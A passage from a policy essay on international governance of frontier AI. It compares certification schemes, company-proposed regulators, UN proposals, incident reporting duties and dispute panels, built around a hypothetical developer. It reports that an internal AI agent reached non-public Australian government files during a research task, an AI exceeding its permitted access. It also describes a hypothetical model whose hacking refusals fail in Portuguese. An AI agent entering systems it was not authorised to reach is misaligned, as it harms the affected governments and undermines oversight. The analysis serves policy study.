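The import ban would cover much more than chatbots, because Trager and colleagues want it to include AI used in developing a product. If the United States had no certificate, a German company that designed a car's brakes with Larkfield's model could not sell the car in Brazil. That is a serious threat, but it would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a brake by inspecting it.

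### Precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

Three existing bodies work in a similar way, and none of them can punish a state directly:

| Body | What it audits | What other states do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How each state oversees its airlines and airports | They can bar that state's airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | How each state applies shipping rules | They can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port |
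| Financial Action Task Force | Each state's laws against money laundering, and whether they work in practice | They treat business with a state on its "grey" or "black" list as risky |

Trager and colleagues give some evidence of success. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft also improved a lot, and a country can pass every recommended law without catching many money launderers.

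States in these systems still act on their own in an emergency. In 2015 a charter flight from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert, and Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort's airport. ICAO can investigate such a case and propose improvements, but each state decides for itself when to stop flights.

AI certification would need to leave states the same freedom. A certificate shows that a state has a competent regulator, but competent regulators can still approve unsafe products. The FAA was among the world's most respected regulators when it approved the 737 MAX.

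### What if the United States refused?

The great powers broadly agree about aviation safety, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these states' interests diverge over AI. A government might use the audits to learn about a rival's companies. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for the leading nuclear states.

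A seat might not be enough to persuade the United States to join. If it stayed out, members would have to give up American models or break their own rule. The best substitutes would be Chinese, and China might stay out too. Even if the United States wanted to join, it would probably fail an honest audit today, because it has no regulator with the necessary powers.

Members could also lose a large market later. Suppose, using invented figures, that Brazil's AI-related trade is worth $8 billion a year with the EU, $4 billion with other members and $5 billion with an uncertified United States. As a member, Brazil keeps $12 billion of trade and gives up $5 billion. If the EU left, Brazil would have $4 billion of trade if it stayed and $13 billion if it left. Brazil would leave too, and its departure would make it harder for the others to stay.

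*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a narrower sanction, under which only states with a certified regime could import advanced chips. This would be easier to apply because chips are physical objects, and at many stages of production only one to three companies in the world can do the work. But the threat works best against countries trying to catch up. American companies design most of the leading chips, so it would worry the United States only if Taiwan, which makes them, joined in. Taiwan would be unlikely to join because it depends on American military support.

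Members could begin with a measure milder than a ban, such as extra testing of models from uncertified states. European ports already inspect ships more often when they fly the flag of a low-ranked state.

### How fast could the auditors work?

Money-laundering laws took ten years to improve, while developers release new models every few months. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government decided that the model was dangerous. An audit of American law could not have established this in time, and it would not have been designed to assess whether a model was dangerous.

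Trager and colleagues rely on national regulators for speed, rather than on a central inspectorate that refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics would slow the response. Their approach is sound if the home regulator wants to act. If it doesn't, the organisation can withdraw the state's certificate, but this would punish a whole country for one model and probably come after the harm.

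Setting up the organisation might be quicker than running it. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, though the United States had called the meeting and wanted an agreement. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with just a few major players.

Countries without frontier developers would gain a say in the rules and cheap access to inspectors. Countries with such developers would keep their secrets, and large companies would face similar rules everywhere. Two of the twelve people who wrote the full proposal worked at Microsoft but were not speaking for the company.

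### Three plans from the AI companies

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan in the summer of 2026. All three want outside testing before release and want the United States to take the lead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an American agency modelled on the FAA. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. These powers would give the United States the authority over Larkfield that it now lacks. Most schemes for home-state leadership would need a similar agency.

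In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American securities brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover models from any country, including open-weight models. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

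Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States. In an article quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wrote that it would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Under Trager and colleagues' jurisdictional certification, hosts would refuse products from badly regulated states, whereas Altman would withhold products from states that break the forum's rules. A host that suspended Larkfield's model against the forum's advice might worry about losing access to the next model.

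TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably to Hassabis's plan. Their companies have much to gain from it. A 30-day review would be far more predictable than another order like the one against Anthropic in June, and large developers can afford the tests. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to satisfy a body funded by its bigger rivals.

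Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that by mid-July the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. They compare industry funding to the system in which companies paid agencies to rate their debt, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the standards, and would have independent institutions carry out the tests.

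They also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, so they propose reserving seats for allied governments. That would let allies argue for stricter tests, but a government that lost the argument would still need its own law to stop a model.

### Hosts that set their own terms

A host state can avoid relying on anyone else by requiring developers to follow its rules to enter its market, as the EU does. But this takes a large market and skilled testers, and most countries have neither.

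In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) advised Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, while keeping the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The proposed law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, so it could apply to Larkfield even if Larkfield had no British customers.

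The word "foreseeable" is meant to limit the power, but it could cause trouble because new models often behave in ways their developers didn't expect. Larkfield might argue that nobody could have predicted the first theft from a British bank, though it could hardly say that about a second one.

This advice comes closest of the published proposals to combining home-state leadership with host emergency powers. Britain would avoid repeating other countries' tests, and British companies could build on foreign models with less worry about their safety. But Britain alone would decide whose assurances were credible and what counted as an emergency. Caputo and colleagues also want a network of regulators that give each other assurances, but they acknowledge that no single state can create this network.

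### A body under the United Nations

In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call for stronger control of frontier models. Hindustan Times counted 22 leaders who endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

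Most of the signatories govern host states, which would gain expert testers and a voice in decisions now made in Washington and Beijing. The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The institution also might not be able to stop a model. It could convene governments, but they would have to act under their own laws.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not listed as signing the call. The first four hold all but one of the vetoes on the UN Security Council, so an institution that depended on the council for enforcement could not act against their wishes.

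Some of the absent governments had their own plans. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. China had called for an organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. China would have more influence in such a body than in Altman's forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive described that forum as a space for democratic countries.

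### A lead that can lose its position

A mixed design would take audits from jurisdictional certification and the emergency power from the Oxford advice. Other states would recognise a home authority as the lead regulator only if it met minimum standards, as bank supervisors agreed in 1992. For AI, these might require that the authority:

- can test its developers' models without their consent, including models they use only internally;
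- can order a repair or suspension within hours;
- has enough skilled staff who are independent of the developers;
- has a legal duty to count harm abroad as well as at home;
- must answer a host's urgent request by a fixed deadline.

As long as a lead met these standards, hosts would accept its tests and not use their own powers. If the lead missed a deadline or refused to act despite good evidence, the host could temporarily suspend the model concerned. If the lead lost recognition altogether, hosts could again regulate all of its developers in the ordinary way.

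Each host could judge for itself whether a deadline was missed, since anyone can check a date. Recognition should be a joint decision based on regular audits, because a host acting alone might withdraw it to gain an advantage in an unrelated trade dispute.

Developers would have a reason to want a strong regulator at home. If ten host governments each required a test that cost Larkfield $5 million, recognition would save it $50 million on every model. Larkfield might then lobby Congress for an agency that could qualify. But Brazil can offer this saving only if it already requires a test. The EU could offer it, though it would have to amend the AI Act to let the Commission accept a foreign evaluation in place of its own.

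| Design | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | Who can stop a model | What a distrustful state can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | International organisation | Home regulator, or the organisation at its request | Home regulator | Audit the home state itself, or seek withdrawal of its certificate |
| Amodei's agency | United States | Qualified third parties | US agency | Use its own law |
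| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | United States, in its own market, once the tests are mandatory | Use its own law |
| Altman's forum | Forum led by the United States | Experts who advise the forum | Members, by withholding access | Object within the forum, or use its own law and risk losing access |
| Market access | Each host | Each host | Each host, in its own market | Rely on its own tests |
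| Oxford advice | Britain | Foreign regulators that Britain trusts | Britain, in an emergency | Reject the foreign assurance |
| UN institution | The institution | Not settled | National authorities | Ask for a meeting, or use its own law |
| Mixed design | Participating states together | Recognised home regulator | Home regulator, or a host for a short time if the lead falls short | Use its revived powers and challenge recognition |

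### An American, a Chinese and a French developer

Suppose three developers each release a model that helps thieves break into Brazilian banks. Larkfield runs its model on its own servers. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, publishes its model's weights. Mistral, a Paris company, sells access to its model from data centres in France.

The US-led plans would give Washington the firmest control over Larkfield, but no clear duty to use it for Brazilians. Certification would help if the United States agreed to take part. The mixed design would protect Brazil's position without American agreement, because Brazil would keep all its powers until an American regulator qualified. However, Brazil could still use those powers to stop only activities within its reach.

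None of the designs could recall Moonshot's weights once they are published. They could help only by requiring a test before publication, and TechCentral points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to one. Moonshot could give up its American business and publish the weights anyway, and Americans could still download them.

A Chinese regulator would be better placed to qualify as a lead, but it would need new powers over models that companies use internally or release only abroad. China would also have to let foreigners audit the regulator, and it might accept audits more readily from a UN body than from a US-led group.

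Mistral's case is unusual because the European Commission, not the French government, has the main powers over its models. An international organisation would therefore have to certify the EU as a single jurisdiction. Hassabis's plan would require Mistral to submit each frontier model to a body funded mostly by its larger American rivals before selling it in the United States. Mistral would have good reason to ask whether those rivals, or anyone else, would see the results.

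The Commission comes closest of the three home authorities to meeting the minimum standards, since it can test a model without consent and order it off the market. It would still need wider powers over internal models and dangerous models that break no rule. If states began recognising lead regulators now, they would probably start with the EU, and most frontier models would remain outside the scheme.

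## What must home and host authorities tell each other, and who settles disputes?

None of these designs helps a host state that doesn't know it has a problem. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

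OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, and says it found no sign that the agent saw patient records or personal information. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor. But a more harmful breach could have gone unreported for just as long.

### Where the time went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. The team then wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where the public reports security flaws.

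Staff there saw the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September.

| Stage | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 55 | A duty to monitor agents while they run |
| From that record to the email | 29 | A reporting deadline that starts on discovery |
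| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A contact point that someone watches day and night |

OpenAI may have found the breach a little before 12 August, which would move some days from the first row to the second. Had New York's 72-hour deadline applied, notice would have been due by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it came. Monitoring training runs as they happen, which OpenAI now does, would have saved more time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours.

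California's existing law would probably not have helped. It mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and it does not require the state's emergency office to warn a foreign government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone, and that it had learned to report even partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Because the developer has the logs, it has to bear the first duty to report.

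Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the inquiry's final report. The recommendations include clear reporting deadlines and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. They would also stop regulators from penalising a company based on some of the information it was required to report, though regulators could still investigate independently. This protection would give the company less reason to spend a month checking facts with its lawyers before reporting.

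The Australian government plans a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not yet published a deadline in hours. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a separate government review as recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the review's findings.

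### Five kinds of message

A developer's report to its home authority helps a host only if someone passes it on. If the home state leads, the authorities also need to exchange information that the developer would not send them. The deadlines in this table are suggestions.

| Message | Who sends it | When | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer to its home authority and the affected host, with a check by the home authority that it arrived | Within 24 hours of discovery | The model version, the systems affected and what is still unknown |
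| Test results | Whichever authority ran the test | Before release, and again if a later test contradicts them | The version, the languages, the method in outline and the failures |
| Planned release | Home authority | Two weeks before | The date, the new abilities and any unresolved concerns |
| Intended order | The authority that plans it, home or host | Before the order takes effect, or at the same moment in an extreme emergency | The evidence, the scope and the expiry date |
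| Refusal to act | Home authority | By the deadline for its answer | The reasons and the evidence behind them |

The duty to announce orders must apply to home authorities too. When Washington restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied governments and companies lost access to the models within hours. Even a day's notice would have let them move urgent work elsewhere.

An authority that refuses to act should also give its reasons. If the American authority tells Brazil only that it will not act against Larkfield, Brazil can't tell whether the Americans tested the model and found it safe, have not finished testing, or consider the harm to Brazilians minor. Each reason would justify a different response.

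Governments also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. Two analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for warnings between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country would probably trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met only Triolo's threshold.

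A low threshold produces many more reports. OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A reasonable compromise would be immediate notice to the country concerned whenever an agent enters a government system or essential service without permission, and a monthly list of all other incidents.

### Secrets and leaks

Larkfield could object that a test report reveals how its safeguards work, which a rival would like to know. Confidentiality agreements can address much of this concern. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement between them guarantees adequate protection. The testers could also leave out how Larkfield trained the model and report only how it behaved.

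Classified findings are harder to share. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign army is using Larkfield's model only because it has a source inside that army. Agencies often write a second version of a report that gives the conclusion without the source. US authorities could use one to tell Brazil which function to disable and how soon, but Brazil would have little evidence to show a judge if Larkfield challenged its order.

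Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 20 authorities has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With five authorities it is about 10%. Criminals could learn an attack from a leak before anyone has repaired the flaw, and the leak could move Larkfield's share price. The technical details should go only to the authorities that need them to test or repair something, while the others receive a short warning.

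Officials also worry about embarrassment. Australian staff discussed whether OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Such an agreement is sensible until the flaw is fixed, but it should expire then.

### Why a home authority might withhold bad news

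Confidentiality rules would not be enough if the home authority preferred the host not to know. *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* (Holthausen and Rønde, 2004) models two national supervisors who exchange information about a bank that operates in both countries. Each cares only about its own country's welfare. Economists call their messages cheap talk because sending one has no direct consequences for the sender and the other side cannot check it.

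The supervisors can reliably make the best decision about closing the bank only if their interests match perfectly, but they do better the closer their interests are. The bank can also escape closure by choosing where to invest.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the danger Larkfield's model poses to Brazil is scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and only the American authority knows the actual score. Brazil benefits from suspending the model if the score is above 40. The American authority also counts Larkfield's lost sales, so it wants Brazil to suspend the model only if the score is above 70.

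If Brazil believed any score it received, the Americans would report a number below 40 whenever the true score was between 40 and 70. Brazil can work this out, so it has no reason to believe exact scores. The Americans can still credibly report whether the score is above 70 ("dangerous") or not ("acceptable"). The average score after an "acceptable" report is 35, so Brazil leaves the model running. That is the wrong decision whenever the true score is between 40 and 70, which happens 30% of the time.

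If Brazil's threshold were 30, an average of 35 would be too dangerous, and Brazil would suspend every model, including the safe ones, whatever the American authority said. The American authority would then be worse off because Brazil didn't believe it, which gives it a reason to let Brazil see the evidence.

AI regulators can escape this problem more easily than the supervisors in the model, because another team can repeat a test. Brazil can also suspect that test results are bad if it knows they exist and the United States refuses to share them. Confidentiality agreements strengthen this suspicion by removing the most innocent reason for refusing.

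### The channels that exist

Ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. They have compared methods and tested models together, including in several languages. The network gives their testers shared techniques and personal contacts, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or a member to disclose a bad result.

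The Australian inquiry would give the network a larger role. According to Piper Alderman, the inquiry suggested that companies training models abroad could meet Australia's evaluation requirements through the institutes and related organisations. This would save Australia from repeating tests if the institutes had the models before release. Britain's institute did not have Mythos 5.1 before its release.

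The EU also cooperates with Canada and Britain on evaluations, but the Commission must carry out its own before it acts against a systemic risk.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,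 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent emphasised a different result. He said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

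The channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Washington relies largely on voluntary arrangements, so American officials might have nothing to share because the company had not told them.

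Talks and telephone lines let a government send a warning, but a binding duty settles when it must send one, to whom, and what follows if it doesn't. Governments accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl explosion until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to "forthwith" notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the countries that an accident may affect. Other countries can also measure radiation for themselves, an advantage that an AI convention would lack.

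### A procedure for emergencies

An agreement between home and host states could have five parts:

1. **Contact points.** Each state names one office that answers day and night and can reach the people who take decisions. Developers send it their reports too, so that nobody has to guess which inbox to use.
2. **A college for each developer.** Larkfield's home authority and its most important hosts meet regularly. Smaller states share a seat and receive every warning that concerns them. Banking colleges could exchange information but often could not agree on action, so this one needs fixed procedures for disagreement.
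3. **Joint tests.** At least two authorities test each frontier model before release, in more than one language. They keep their access afterwards, because arranging it during an emergency could take days.
4. **A deadline.** The home authority has 24 hours to answer an urgent request. It can act, refuse with reasons, or leave the matter to the host. If it doesn't answer, the host may act.
5. **A disputes panel.** Three people from countries outside the dispute decide within 24 hours whether a host's order may stay in force.

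A host facing immediate losses could act before the 24-hour deadline passed, but it would then have to show why it could not wait.

### Seventy-two hours

Suppose that Brazil and the United States have joined such an agreement, and that an American regulator now has the power to order repairs.

- **Hour 0.** A bank in São Paulo reports that an agent is emptying customers' accounts and that its code looks like the work of Larkfield's newest model. Brazil's duty officer telephones the American one, asks for a worldwide repair and sends the college a one-page warning.
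- **Hour 2.** The American authority confirms the request and tells Larkfield to preserve its logs.
- **Hour 5.** The Americans send their test results. The model refused nearly every hacking request in English, but nobody had tested it in Portuguese.
- **Hour 7.** A second bank reports thefts. Brazil decides that it can't wait for the American answer. It informs the college that Larkfield must stop the model from running code for Brazilian customers, except hospitals, for up to two weeks.
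- **Hour 8.** The order takes effect, and Larkfield complies.
- **Hour 14.** The American authority objects. It suspects that the thieves used another company's open-weight model, and says that the order is disrupting thousands of businesses. The college asks British and Singaporean testers to try the same hacking requests in English and Portuguese.
- **Hour 24.** The American authority refuses to order a worldwide repair and sends its reasons.
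- **Hour 26.** It asks the panel to end Brazil's order, which stays in force while the panel considers it.
- **Hour 40.** The testers report that the model refused 97% of the requests in English but only 62% in Portuguese. Larkfield's logs match 19 of the 30 known thefts.
- **Hour 50.** The panel rules that Brazil had enough evidence to act, but that the order should cover only customers whose identity Larkfield has not verified. Brazil narrows it.
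- **Hour 66.** Larkfield installs a better filter for Portuguese everywhere, and the testers find that it works.
- **Hour 72.** Brazil lifts the order and sends the college an account of what it did.

The Americans were partly right, since 11 of the thefts did not match Larkfield's logs. Their objection led to a narrower order, but Brazil did not have to wait for them to agree. The repair also protected people in Portugal and Mozambique, whose governments had not requested it.

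If the testers had found no difference between the languages and the logs had matched no thefts, the panel would have ended the order at hour 50. In the earlier example, disabling this function cost $200,000 a day plus a one-time $1 million, so a mistaken order lasting 42 hours would have cost about $1.35 million.

The timetable depends on Larkfield keeping useful logs and on the testers already having access to the model. If either were missing, the panel might have to rule at hour 50 on little more than the bank's suspicions. In that case, the panel should let a narrow order continue for a few days and set a date for a second ruling.

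### Judges for states without a common court

Inside the EU, the Commission or a board of regulators can settle disputes between home and host authorities. Brazil and the United States have no such body between them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Even the court's urgent orders usually take weeks.

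Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan, a neutral expert decides certain technical questions, such as whether a dam's design complies with the treaty, and a court of arbitration decides legal disputes. AI disputes could usefully be divided in the same way. Testers from uninvolved countries would establish what Larkfield's model does, and the panel would decide whether Brazil's order was proportionate.

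The Indus Waters Treaty also shows that disputes can take too long to settle and that a party can suspend its commitments. A neutral expert took almost two years to decide a dispute over the Baglihar dam, and in 2025 India announced that it was holding the treaty in abeyance after an attack in Kashmir. To decide disputes faster, a panel for AI would need members appointed in advance and on call.

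The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague could provide the staff. It mainly helps states set up tribunals for particular disputes, and its secretary-general can choose arbitrators when the parties can't agree. Brazil and the United States could each strike some names from a standing list, and the secretary-general could choose three of the rest. Anyone who had recently worked for Larkfield or one of its rivals would have to recuse themselves.

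A state might still ignore the result. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, and it rejected the tribunal's ruling in 2016. The panel should therefore be able to proceed without one of the parties, and its rulings should have effects that don't depend on the loser's cooperation. If the panel upheld Brazil's order, other members could rely on its findings when deciding whether to issue their own orders, and the United States would break the agreement if it retaliated. If the panel rejected the order, Brazil would owe compensation for every hour it kept the order in force afterwards.

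This might work between Brazil and the United States, or between Britain and the EU, because they would have many other reasons to keep the agreement. The United States and China would be unlikely to let outsiders rule on models that their armed forces might use. They might accept a narrower arrangement in which experts from both countries jointly examine an incident's logs and report what happened. For incidents that affect nuclear command systems, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders, and no panel could take over their decision.
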